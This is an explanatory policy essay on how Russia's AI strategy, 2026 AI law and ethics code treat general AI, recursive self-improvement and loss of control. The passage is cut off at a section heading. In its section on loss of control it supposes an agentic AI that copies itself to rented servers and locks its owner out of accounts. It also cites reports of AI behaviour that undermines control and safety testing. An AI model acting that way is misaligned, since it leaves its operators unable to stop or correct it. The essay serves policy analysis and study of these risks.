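# How Russia, China, Japan, India and the Gulf States Treat General AI, Self-Improvement and Loss of Control in Official Documents

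## The three ideas and how to read an official document

Artificial general intelligence, recursive self-improvement and loss of control are ideas from AI research that governments have begun to address in strategies, laws, ethics codes and risk frameworks. Russia, China, Japan, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have all published such documents. Treatment of the three ideas varies widely, and general AI can be a national goal in one document, a danger in another and missing from a third. The wording is evidence of whether a government mainly wants to protect its independence, guard against dangerous systems, or both. Those priorities affect what it could agree on with other governments.

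"Non-Western" is a loose label for these countries, though commentators often use it. Japan is a member of the G7 and an ally of the United States, and the group does not act as a bloc on AI risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists China, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates among the countries that nominated experts to its advisory panel, but not Russia or Qatar.

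### What the three terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. An AGI could do a company's accounts, draft a lease and learn to use its warehouse software, whereas a chess program can only play chess.

Researchers define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for a hypothetical system that equals or beats people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), requires only roughly median human ability across a very broad set of tasks. A minister could therefore announce AGI under the DeepMind definition while the stricter goal was still some way off. Russian state documents usually use "strong" AI to mean much the same thing as AGI. General-purpose AI is a different category despite the similar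 name, so rules for it are not rules for AGI. It covers existing models that can do a variety of tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The most capable of these models at a given time are called frontier AI.

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which then does the same. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, opens by quoting Good's argument.

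Ordinary learning from data is something else. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, explain the difference with a robot that is learning to grasp. If the robot drops things and adjusts its grip in response, it has become better at grasping. Suppose it also works out that it has seen too few objects slip, changes the way it gathers practice data, and keeps using the new way in later training. Now it has changed how it gets better. Han and colleagues write the robot's skill as $x$, its method of improving as $\varphi$ and its experience as $D$:

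$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t)$$

The first equation describes learning, in which the current method $\varphi_t$ turns experience into new skill. The second describes a revision of the method itself. In ordinary learning, $\varphi$ stays the same from round to round, even as $x$ rises. The process becomes recursive when the revised $\varphi$ is used in the first equation to produce the next gain in skill. The revised method may not be better, so Han and colleagues ask for a separate test in which the old and new methods start from the same skill and use the same resources.

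This rules out some phrases in official texts that sound like self-improvement. *National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is Russia's AI strategy, translated into English by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Its definition of AI includes "self-learning", which is ordinary learning from data. Its list of methods for reaching strong AI includes "automatic machine learning", which usually means software that searches for better training methods. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) classifies such a search as recursive only if the system also improves the search itself.

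The opposite mistake is to look only for a program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the self-improvement loop can also run through a research organisation in which people, AI agents and automated tests share the work. The leading companies already work partly in this way. In November 2026 the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had made two years' worth of benchmark progress in one year, judged by the pace of earlier years. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI help with writing code, as Salvaggio reports. A clause that covered only self-modifying programs would leave out most of this work.

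Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. For example, a shop might hand its ordering to an agentic AI, meaning one that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision, and the agent might start buying stock that nobody wants. If the owner switches it off, that is a malfunction. But if the agent has copied itself to rented servers and locked the owner out of the accounts, and nobody can stop it, that is a small case of loss of control.

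Misuse by people is a separate risk from loss of control. A fraudster who has a chatbot write scam letters is in full control of the tool, and the harm comes from the fraudster's intent. Bengio and colleagues therefore discuss malicious use separately in their report and place loss of control under malfunctions. They note that the two can overlap, since somebody could deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control. They also distinguish "passive" loss of control, in which no system resists anyone but people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer exercise control.

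There is no agreed definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the published definitions in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* and found that they disagree even on whether the loss must be permanent. The International AI Safety Report implies that it must be, or nearly so, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not. A bill in the US Senate would count a system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended, so the shop's unwanted orders might qualify before any system had escaped.

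Experts also disagree about how likely the severe cases are. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates their plausibility as weak but recommends continued monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expresses more concern. It describes AI behaviour that undermines control as already a major challenge to safety testing and an early warning of worse problems.

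Human control is the requirement that people can direct, override or stop an AI system, and governments differ on how strictly they state it. China's AI safety framework contains the principle that people keep the final decision, which is a sensible safeguard for a hospital or a power grid. That principle can appear in a document written with no thought of a system escaping human control, so on its own it does not count as a mention of loss of control.

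### Three claims that go by the name of sovereignty

Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to build and run key technology without depending on foreign suppliers. In a typical definition, the Russian strategy describes it as a necessary level of national self-sufficiency in AI, which the state reaches partly through the predominant use of domestic technology. A sovereign model is an AI model built and run under a state's own jurisdiction, although Russian law defines the term more narrowly.

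Governments make two other claims in similar language. The first is that they have the right to write their own rules. A country can decide what models may do on its territory even if it imports all of them, and it may adopt someone else's rules even if its own models are excellent. The second is that they should have an equal voice abroad. In a foreword to the International AI Safety Report, India's IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that India has "a key role in shaping global AI safety efforts". This is a claim to influence and implies nothing about whose chips or models India uses.

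The distinction matters for international cooperation. A government that wants its own rules may still accept common tests for dangerous models, and one that wants a voice in international talks has a reason to join them. A government that wants self-sufficiency will find it harder to cooperate when that means letting foreigners inspect its technology or control the supply.

### How much weight a text carries

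A sentence about runaway AI means more in a statute than in a conference speech. The usual order, from heaviest to lightest, is this:

| Kind of text | Who adopts it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The legislature | Everyone within its scope, private companies included |
| Presidential decree | The head of state | Chiefly ministries and other state bodies |
| Cabinet decision | The government as a whole | Ministries, which have to plan accordingly |
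| Ministry guideline | One or more ministries | Usually nobody outside government, though firms that need the ministry's goodwill tend to comply |
| Standards-body framework | A technical committee | Nobody, until a regulator or a law adopts it |
| Voluntary code | Companies or associations, sometimes with the state | Those who sign, by promise only |
| Speech | One official | Nobody |

This ranking is a rule of thumb. In the Gulf monarchies a ruler's decree can itself be law, and some statutes contain clauses so general that a court could hardly apply them. Any draft ranks well below the final version.

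The Russian decree is a good example of the second row. When Vladimir Putin approved the AI strategy in October 2019, he also ordered the government to draw up a federal AI project, report to him every year and fund the work in the budgets up to 2030. Government programmes and the plans of state-owned companies must build on the strategy, and its principles are obligatory for those who carry it out. These are real commitments, but the state makes them to itself, and none of these orders sets a penalty for a private developer.

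Strong wording in a non-binding text, such as a speech, proves little, because nobody has to fund it, no company risks a fine over it, and the speaker can drop it next time. It shows that someone close to the drafting had the idea and that nobody with a veto removed it. When the same idea has to go into a binding text, ministries and companies have reason to object, and it may be removed. Something like this happened with China's rules for generative AI. An initial draft of a technical document mentioned long-term risks, including deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. The first draft of the more authoritative national standard that developed from it had no such passage.

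Voluntary guidance can be an early sign of binding rules, especially in China. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the country's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document that two bodies under the internet regulator released in September 2025. Four months after the first version, the standards committee behind the framework published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does.

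The ranking does not cover documents by international groups of experts. People from India's IT ministry, a Chinese state research academy and Japan's AI Safety Institute contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which states that it is not a policy document. (An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests AI models and advises its government on their risks.) The national nominees to the International AI Safety Report gave only technical feedback. Such participation shows that a government has access to people who know the subject, but does not commit the government to anything.

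### One word for safety and security

Chinese *anquan* and Russian *bezopasnost* each cover both safety and security, so a translator into English has to pick one. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, and secure if it can withstand technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and the translator's choice changes how Article 4 of a draft Chinese AI law reads in English. In CSET's translation, the state "assures the safety of AI". Most readers will think of testing, faulty products and perhaps measures against systems that escape control. With "security" instead, the same Chinese sentence would be a promise to protect AI systems, and maybe the industry, against hackers, spies and foreign pressure. The translator acknowledges both meanings in a note and explains that the English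 varies from case to case.

In China, *anquan* also covers the security of the political order, an important meaning that neither English word suggests. A 2025 Chinese standard for generative AI lists 31 main risks under *anquan*, starting with violations of "core socialist values", according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and in a set of sample questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of an earlier draft, opens with a warning that the draft is mainly about content the Communist Party finds objectionable, though the title would not suggest this to an English reader.

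China Media Project uses this to caution against the view, which it attributes to Sheehan among others, that Chinese policy on *anquan* has begun to include international concerns about catastrophic risk. Both observations can be true, since the term can come to cover new risks while still covering the old ones. To find out whether it does in a particular text, readers can check which risks the text lists under it.

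The Russian strategy poses the same problem on a smaller scale. In CSET's translation, a principle headed "security" first forbids using AI to harm people intentionally, then calls for reducing the risk of negative consequences in general. The ban concerns misuse, while the call to reduce risk is closer to what an English speaker would call safety.

For this reason, anyone citing a document needs to say which language version they used. China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes calls itself the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, but its Chinese name puts development before *anquan* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). An official English text, such as the one China released with Framework 2.0, gives the government's own wording, though perhaps wording chosen for foreign readers. Unofficial translations have no legal standing. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese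 standards, includes one in its *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026), with a notice that the Chinese version prevails. CSET's translation of the Russian strategy uses the 2019 text and does not include later amendments.

### What silence can show

If a search of a document's full text, in the original language and with local synonyms, finds no mention of recursive self-improvement, that shows the document does not discuss it. The government may still be aware of the idea and concerned about it. Officials could address it in another document, in a classified one or under a different name, and a strategy for farming and hospitals is not an obvious place for it.

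Some omissions are still informative. Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, so if a danger is missing, a large group of experts either overlooked it or chose to leave it out. A topic that disappears between two drafts is more informative, because somebody probably removed it. The document's date also matters. In 2019 few officials anywhere had reason to write about AI that builds AI. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reported that by September 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were describing the training of new models as increasingly automated. If a national AI plan from that autumn omits the subject, timing is a less likely explanation.

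### The questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every government's texts.

1. Is AGI a goal, a risk or absent? It can be a goal and a risk at once, as strong AI is in Russia's 2019 strategy.
2. Do the drafters name recursive self-improvement? The test is whether they describe AI that changes how later AI comes about. Words like "self-learning" do not pass it.
3. Do they name loss of control? A general demand for human oversight is weaker evidence than a passage about systems that people can no longer stop.
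4. Who has to do what? An instruction with an addressee, a deadline and a budget is a policy. If the text has only a hope that "relevant parties" will pay attention, the answers to the first three questions describe what officials were thinking about, and hardly anything that a developer or a ministry must do.

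## Russia's strategy and AI law: strong AI and sovereign models

Russia has had a national AI strategy since October 2019 and an AI law since July 2026. The strategy treats strong AI (the Russian term for AGI) as a goal for researchers. The law uses similar wording, but applies it to large models in general, including ordinary chatbots. Its most important categories depend on who made a model and where it runs.

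### Strong AI in the 2019 strategy

Vladimir Putin approved the strategy in Decree 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). Paragraph 5 defines "prospective artificial intelligence techniques" as techniques for making fundamentally new products. One of their purposes is to develop strong AI. The examples include solving various problems autonomously, designing physical objects automatically, automatic machine learning, and learning from scarce or partly labelled data. Researchers in many countries were already working on these topics in 2019. The paragraph shows that the government wanted research in this direction, but it sets out no plan to build strong AI and gives no date or performance target for it.

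Paragraph 9 distinguishes strong AI from weak AI, which can solve only highly specialised problems, and classifies the machine learning of the time as weak. Strong AI, by contrast, would think, deal with others and handle many kinds of problem much as people do, and it would adjust when conditions change. The paragraph describes this as a complex scientific problem and says that solving it might lead to "negative consequences" as well as benefits.

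The rest of the sentence attributes the harm to "the social and technological changes that accompany the development of artificial intelligence technologies". This suggests a concern about people such as bookkeepers losing their jobs as the technology spreads, rather than about runaway AI. The Russian original, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019), has the same structure. The first principle in paragraph 19 fits that reading, since it protects the right to work and promises people a chance to learn the skills they need in a digital economy. "Technological changes" is vague enough to include a system that escapes control, but the document does not describe one.

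Russia's AI strategy is more specific about the danger of having too little AI. Paragraph 16 describes how a few leading participants in the world market are securing their dominance and raising barriers against everyone else. Paragraph 18 warns that Russia will fall behind economically and technologically if it does not develop competitive AI.

Paragraph 8 contains the nearest thing to human control in this part of the strategy, though it is easy to miss in English. It explains that neural networks are very hard to interpret, so their results, in CSET's translation, "may be rejected by the user". In the Russian text, a person (*chelovek*) may doubt the results and overrule them. The passage is still about trust. The drafters treated the opacity of AI as a possible obstacle to its development and did not present the power to overrule it as a safeguard.

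Technological sovereignty is the fourth of the seven obligatory principles in paragraph 19. CSET's translation uses "self-sufficiency" for the Russian *samostoyatelnost*, which can also mean independence, or the ability to act for oneself. Under that looser meaning, a country could modify a foreign model and run it at home instead of making its own. The strategy provides for the "predominant" use of domestic technology, which leaves some room for foreign technology. It also encourages exports and the recruitment of specialists from abroad.

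### The 2024 amendments

Putin amended the strategy on 15 February 2024 with Decree 124. According to DataGuidance's *Russia*, a short summary for lawyers, the new definitions include "strong artificial intelligence" and "large generative models", the kind behind chatbots. In the 2019 version, the drafters explained strong AI only in paragraph 9 and gave it no separate entry among the definitions in paragraph 5. Decree 124 made it a formal term of Russian planning, although a definition alone does not give any ministry a task.

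The principles also changed. DataGuidance lists a humanistic approach, respect for human autonomy and free will, and a risk-based approach, none of which was among the seven principles of 2019. Respect for autonomy is related to human control, but a system under human control can still violate autonomy. For example, a chatbot that manipulates a customer into buying a more expensive phone violates the customer's autonomy, even though the shop can switch it off at any time. A risk-based approach could be more useful for dangerous systems because it implies stricter treatment of systems that could do more harm, though its usefulness depends on which risks officials decide to count.

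### The presidential commission

In February 2026 Putin issued a decree setting up a commission on AI. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* reports that the commission must analyse "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinate measures to "neutralize" them. The decree also ordered regional leaders to set up similar commissions by 1 June 2026.

The co-chairs are Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Putin's staff. The other members include Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, the ministers for the economy, finance and digital development, and Alexander Bortnikov, who runs the FSB, the domestic security service. Presidential aide Alexey Dyumin is also a member, as are German Gref, head of the state-run bank Sberbank, and Tigran Khudaverdyan, a former executive of the internet company Yandex. Sberbank and Yandex develop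 two of the best-known Russian chatbots.

The commission includes a defence minister and a security chief, so "threats" probably include sabotage, espionage and hostile uses of AI. The wording is also broad enough to cover loss of control, and the commission could take up that subject without a new decree. Its other tasks suggest different priorities. TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development* lists measures for technological leadership, including foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), computing capacity, electronic components and the electricity to run them. Neither report mentions testing models for dangerous behaviour, which an AI safety institute would do.

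### How the law took shape

The lawyers' guide *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026) ("The AI Law in Russia") dates the first published version of the bill to 18 March and describes it as covering the whole cycle of developing, introducing and using AI systems. The version that parliament passed in July is much narrower. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's update, explains that a presidential council on civil legislation had criticised the original, partly for contradicting the Civil Code. The drafters then removed a ban on cross-border AI, a category of "trusted models" and the provisions on liability for harm, leaving mainly a law to support Russian developers.

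Safety rules may have been postponed rather than abandoned. Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) ("Law on Supporting the Development of AI Technologies"), a client note from another firm, still lists the March bill among laws in preparation and links this legislative work to the safe use of AI.

The Duma, the lower house, held the first reading of the shortened bill on 7 July and the other two on 8 July, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026). The upper house approved it on 17 July, and the signed law appeared on the official portal on 26 July. The law has only 13 articles and leaves most of the detail to the government.

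### Does an ordinary chatbot count?

The law covers what it calls large foundation models. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, divide the definition into six conditions, and a program has to meet all of them. One is a minimum of 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Suppose a company offers a general chatbot with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer:

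| Condition in the law | The 7-billion-parameter chatbot |
|---|---|
| Intellectual tasks at or above human level | Probably, depending on the exact wording |
| Uses algorithms and learns from datasets | Yes, like every language model |
| Finds patterns, gives information, decides or predicts, for goals that a person sets | Yes; the user's request sets the goal |
| Serves as a basis for other software | Yes, if developers can build it into, say, a help desk |
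| At least 1 billion parameters | Yes, seven times over |
| Works for a large number of different tasks | Yes: it translates, summarises and writes code |

Only the first condition needs much argument. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) quotes the law as covering software "intended to perform" tasks at human level, and the Russian wording in Firm.One's note (*prednaznachennaya*) confirms this. Thotahewage and Tarasenko, of the law firm Lidings, paraphrase it as a program that "performs" such tasks, which would let a company object that its small model makes too many mistakes. Under the law's own wording, the test is the program's purpose. Anyone who sells a chatbot to draft letters presumably intends it to draft them about as well as a clerk, so the chatbot qualifies.

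The size threshold excludes very little. Denuo notes that businesses already use models with 3 billion or more parameters. Website recommendation systems and other specialised programs fall outside the law, whatever their size, because they are too narrow.

The 2019 strategy also distinguished strong AI by its breadth. Its general definition of AI already required results comparable to a person's, but only on "specific tasks", while strong AI would solve various problems as a person does. The 2026 definition combines human-level results with a large number of different tasks, so wording close to the 2019 description of strong AI now applies to common products.

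The law's definition of a large foundation model only partly matches paragraph 9's definition of strong AI, which also required a system to think and to adapt to changing conditions. A chatbot whose parameters stay fixed after training adapts only within a conversation, if at all, so one cannot conclude that Russian law treats every chatbot as strong AI. But the law's definition does put a modest chatbot in the same class as a future system able to do most intellectual work. An official who wanted stricter rules for the future system would need another criterion.

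The condition about goals is based on the assumption that a person sets them. That fairly describes a chatbot answering a question, but loss of control begins when a person no longer sets the system's goals.

According to Firm.One, the law's general definition of AI, which is separate from the six conditions, refers to an ability to improve one's own functions independently (*samostoyatelno sovershenstvovat svoi funktsii*), where the 2019 strategy had "self-learning". The phrase appears to mean ordinary learning, since the same passage mentions gaining accuracy from new data, but it could also cover an AI system that redesigns its own training. None of the developers' duties described below depends on the phrase. Russia's voluntary AI ethics code has a clause that addresses recursive self-improvement more directly.

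### Sovereign and national models

The law creates two special categories of large foundation model, sovereign and national. Developers in both can receive state support, and the government may decide that only these models are allowed for certain uses. Some conditions apply to both:

- A Russian legal entity must develop the model, with more than half of the votes in the hands of the Russian state or of citizens who hold no other nationality.
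- The data centres that store data and process users' requests must be in Russia and belong to Russian entities.
- The model must pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government still has to set the procedure.

Sovereign and national models differ in how much of the model may come from abroad. The Russian developer of a sovereign model must control every stage of the process and be able to reproduce all of it, including training. Denuo adds that this extends to the "matrix of initial coefficients", meaning the parameters' starting values. A national model may contain foreign components, even an entire foreign model, if they carry an open-source licence. The two meanings of *samostoyatelnost* in the 2019 strategy have, in effect, become two legal categories.

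Even a sovereign model need not be wholly Russian. The ownership rule requires only a Russian majority, which Denuo thinks leaves room for joint ventures with foreign partners. Meduza describes sovereign models as using "exclusively Russian components", but the requirements that the law firms list cover the developer, the model and the data centre, not the chips. A developer could apparently train a sovereign model on American processors if it could obtain them.

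Foreign models remain legal for everyone else, as Thotahewage and Tarasenko point out. The explanatory note mentions state information systems as the main place where the government might exclude them, although the eventual list could be longer. The news agency Interfax reports that the government has this power because *bezopasnost* is important in sensitive areas. Interfax has translated one aim of the law into English in two ways. *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026) refers to the "security" of individuals, society and the state, while *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), published ten days later, refers to their "safety".

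The remedy here is to use a Russian model. That can help if a foreign supplier might withdraw a service or read the data. It helps much less if a model behaves dangerously on its own, because a model trained in Russia can do that too.

### What developers must do, and when

Developers of sovereign and national models must take organisational and technical measures to ensure their models' *bezopasnost* (safety or security). They must also write operating rules, including limits on use and procedures for updating and retiring the models, and keep technical documentation of the models' main parameters and limitations.

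The first duty is open-ended because the law does not list the measures required. Denuo expects later regulations to do so. The rules on taking a model out of service come closest to human control. They might set out, for example, how a hospital should retire an old diagnostic model at the end of a contract. Such rules do not guarantee that people can stop a model that is copying itself to other machines, but the government could build on them.

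The third duty reads differently depending on the translation. Pepeliaev Group writes that the documentation must be good enough to judge whether the model is safe to use. Denuo's English version uses "information security", which would limit the assessment to risks such as leaks and hacking. The Russian text, as Firm.One reports it, has *bezopasnost* without the word "information", so the broader reading is possible.

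According to Pepeliaev Group, these duties do not apply to every developer of a large foundation model. If a Russian bank trained a highly capable AI agent for its trading desk and never applied for special status, it would have none of the three duties, even though the agent is a large foundation model under the law. A start-up that wanted a subsidy for its 7-billion-parameter chatbot would have all three. The safety obligations are therefore a condition of state support and do not increase with a model's capability.

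The law came into force on 1 September 2026, but the provisions on developers and on sovereign and national models do not take effect until 1 March 2027. State systems that already use another model by then need not switch until 1 September 2032, as long as they process and store their data in Russia.

### Few models pass the sovereign test

Critics of the law doubt that Russia has much to protect. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) cites tests of five major Russian models by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe. Four, from Yandex, T-Bank, the phone company MTS and the online retailer Wildberries, were built on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. The fifth, Sberbank's GigaChat, was not, but its developers acknowledge that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, inspired it. GigaChat also failed some fairly basic tasks in the tests.

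Yandex's model seems to fail the sovereign test but could still qualify as national. The company's documentation describes starting training from Qwen's parameters instead of random ones, which makes a full training cycle about ten times faster. Those parameters came from Alibaba, and Yandex cannot reproduce how Alibaba arrived at them. But the national category allows openly licensed foreign models, and Denuo names Qwen as an example of what businesses already build on. Yandex's model would still need to meet the category's requirements for owners and data centres and pass the values check.

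A law cannot easily fix the causes of the shortage. bne IntelliNews puts the combined AI hardware budget of all Russian players at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. Four American companies planned at least $635 billion of capital spending for 2026, over 250 times as much, though not all of it is for AI hardware. Sanctions have cut Russia off from advanced Nvidia chips since 2022. Grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and Russia's own Baikal AI chips are not due until around 2029 or 2030.

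Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch, accuses the law's drafters of "fundamentally ignoring security issues" and of cementing a monopoly for Sberbank and Yandex. Her complaint about safeguards is mostly that citizens get no right to refuse AI or to be protected from automated decisions about their legal status. She lobbies for the wider software industry, so she has a commercial interest in the outcome. Still, Firm.One, which examines the law from a competition-law perspective, also thinks developers of the favoured models risk being treated as dominant companies.

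Sergey Boyarsky, who chairs the Duma's information policy committee, told members that three countries are in the AI race: China, the United States and Russia. The spending figures make that hard to accept. Grigorenko's case for the law is more modest. According to Interfax, the aim was to "mark" Russian AI so that the state could support it and encourage its use in critically important areas. On this view, the label is an incentive to build more models, so it is useful even if few qualify today. The long transition period and the national category fit this explanation, but they also support the critics' main point, since neither would be necessary if Russia already had enough sovereign models.

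### Putin's speech of November 2026

Putin returned to the subject on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference in Moscow. RIA Novosti's *ИИ вышел на качественно иной уровень автономности, заявил Путин* (2026) quotes him as saying AI had reached a "qualitatively different level of autonomy". He said that models that only answered questions a couple of years ago now serve as the brain of AI agents, which plan their work, use other devices, and check and correct their own mistakes. The ability he described, correcting mistakes in a piece of work, does not amount to recursive self-improvement.

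*Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года* (Balakirev, 2026) reports that Putin proposed updating the national AI strategy, which he described as running to 2036 (the 2019 text ran to 2030), and approving a national action plan. The proposal carries more weight than most speeches because Putin himself approves the strategy, a power the new law confirms.

Putin has paid some attention to dangerous AI failures. Vedomosti's *Что сказал Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026) appeared alongside a headline about his call to protect critical infrastructure from AI incidents. RT's *De peligros a beneficios* (2026), a Spanish-language summary by the Russian state broadcaster, reports his warning against handing responsibilities to autonomous systems without thinking. Both remarks are compatible with concern about loss of control, though neither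 describes a system that people can no longer stop.

According to RT, Putin said in the speech that Russia must not return to a situation in which someone presses a button and everything stops working. He was referring to the departure of Western companies and their technology. People who worry about loss of control usually want a reliable way to stop an AI system, but Putin was worried about foreigners having one. Russia has reason to worry, since bne IntelliNews reports that Nvidia can now tell from network delays which country a chip is in and block those in Russia. An international scheme that relied on remote shutdown would raise the same fear, even if its purpose was safety.

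Putin also drew on AI research to argue for Russian models. He said that language models can pass their traits and preferences to other models without anyone noticing, which researchers call subliminal learning. Models trained on "foreign values" could in this way influence millions of users. Therefore, in RT's account, Russia must build its own foundation models and set its own requirements for their safety, quality and behaviour. This argument is in tension with the law Putin had signed four months earlier, which allows a model built directly on Qwen's parameters to become a national model if it passes the values check. Building on those parameters is a more obvious way to inherit foreign preferences than subliminal learning.

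## Russia's AI ethics code: a clause on recursive self-improvement

Russia's national AI ethics code dates from 2021, five years before the AI law. Clause 2.9 is titled "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AI systems", which is unusually specific for an official text of that year. The two sentences under that title do not mention self-improvement.

### Who wrote the code and what it covers

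The AI Alliance, an industry association, drafted the code with the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development, according to ITMO News, ITMO University's news service. Experts from HSE University also took part. The first signatories included Sberbank, Yandex, MTS, the state nuclear corporation Rosatom and several universities.

Joining the code is voluntary. Those who join agree to follow its recommendations, but the text sets no penalty for ignoring them. Membership may count in a company's favour when it applies for support. The code covers only civil uses of AI and only questions that legislation does not already regulate. Its scope should therefore shrink as Russia passes more AI law, but the developers' duties in the 2026 law do not cover self-improvement, so clause 2.9 still applies.

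The code addresses "AI actors", who include developers, customers, data suppliers, operators and the people who write AI regulations. Sberbank and a dentist who buys a program for reading X-rays are both AI actors. Foreign companies also count if their systems run in Russia or affect people there.

### What the two sentences ask for

The first sentence recommends that AI actors cooperate to identify and verify information about how universal ("strong") AI might come about, and to prevent the threats such systems may pose. The second puts the use of strong AI under state control.

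The first task amounts to monitoring a field of research. If an engineer at Yandex read that a new training method would lead to strong AI, the clause would have her discuss the claim with people at Sberbank and help check it. She would not have to disclose what Yandex itself is working on. The clause does not specify who should receive the information or by when. Companies guard this kind of knowledge closely, and elsewhere the code protects their trade secrets even when an outsider assesses a critical system.

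The second task goes a little further than the 2019 strategy. The strategy attributed the possible harm from strong AI to the social and technological changes around it, while the code attributes the threats to the AI systems themselves. This is closer to the idea of loss of control, although the clause does not name that or any other danger.

The term "recursive self-improvement" appears nowhere else in the code's provisions. The code does not define it, say how much of it would be too much, or name a point at which developers must stop. The clause may rest on I. J. Good's assumption that a very capable machine would design even better ones, in which case a rule about strong AI would also cover self-improvement. But either can occur without the other. A coding agent that rewrites the training program for its successor, which then does the same, is an example of recursive self-improvement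 even if every version is useless at anything except code. The clause's heading covers this case, but its two sentences barely address it. Conversely, a strong AI that people had built by hand and never let change would not be self-improving.

The second sentence also applies too late to control self-improvement. It covers the *primenenie* (use or application) of strong AI, whereas systems improve themselves mainly during development. A company could run the process for months in its own data centre, and the state would become involved only when the company wanted to use the result. Setting an AI to design its successor is arguably already a use of it, but the sentence would still apply only once the AI was strong, and by then most of the improvement might already have happened.

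### The Russian text and two English versions

The Russian original is *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*. There are two English versions, the 2021 text, published as the AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, and a later one, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*. They differ in clause 2.9 and in the provisions that affect how to read it (the Russian column is a literal translation):

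| | Russian original | 2021 English | Later English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | "so-called universal ('strong')" | "universal ('strong')" | "so-called universal ('general')" |
| What AI actors identify and verify | Information about ways of creating it | Ways of creating it | Information about ways of designing it |
| What the state controls | The question of its use | Its use | Issues concerning its use |
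| Source of definitions | Current legal acts, planning documents and technical rules | The same | International legal acts and technical regulations |
| Who runs the ethics commission's secretariat | The AI Alliance | The AI Alliance | Left blank |

The change from "strong" to "general" is probably a translator's choice, not a new policy. The 2019 strategy uses the same pair of words as the code, and CSET translates them as "artificial general intelligence, aka strong artificial intelligence". "General" is more familiar to English readers, but they may confuse it with general-purpose AI. A company that offers a translation chatbot could wrongly conclude that clause 2.9 puts its product under state control.

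The 2021 English version has a more serious flaw. It omits "information about", so it refers to verifying a way of creating strong AI, which sounds like testing whether it works. In the Russian version, AI actors check what others say about such methods, which is much safer.

Both English versions also soften the sentence about the state. They use "should" for the Russian verb *dolzhen*, which they translate as "must" in the duty to obey the law. By contrast, the code only recommends that companies cooperate. However, the Russian noun *kontrol* often means checking or inspection, so "control" may sound more forceful in English than the drafters intended.

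The later version also makes it unclear which state is meant. It replaces Russian legislation with the "national legislation" of whoever joins, replaces a "national school" of AI development with an international one, and drops references to national priorities. The document looks like a template for use abroad, since it leaves a blank for the body that runs the commission. A company in Ghana that signed it would presumably take "the state" to mean Ghana. *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) describes spreading the code as official policy and lists the promotion of Russian ethical standards abroad among the aims added to the national strategy in 2024. Its lead author, Andrey Neznamov, chairs the code's ethics commission.

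### Supervision and moral choice

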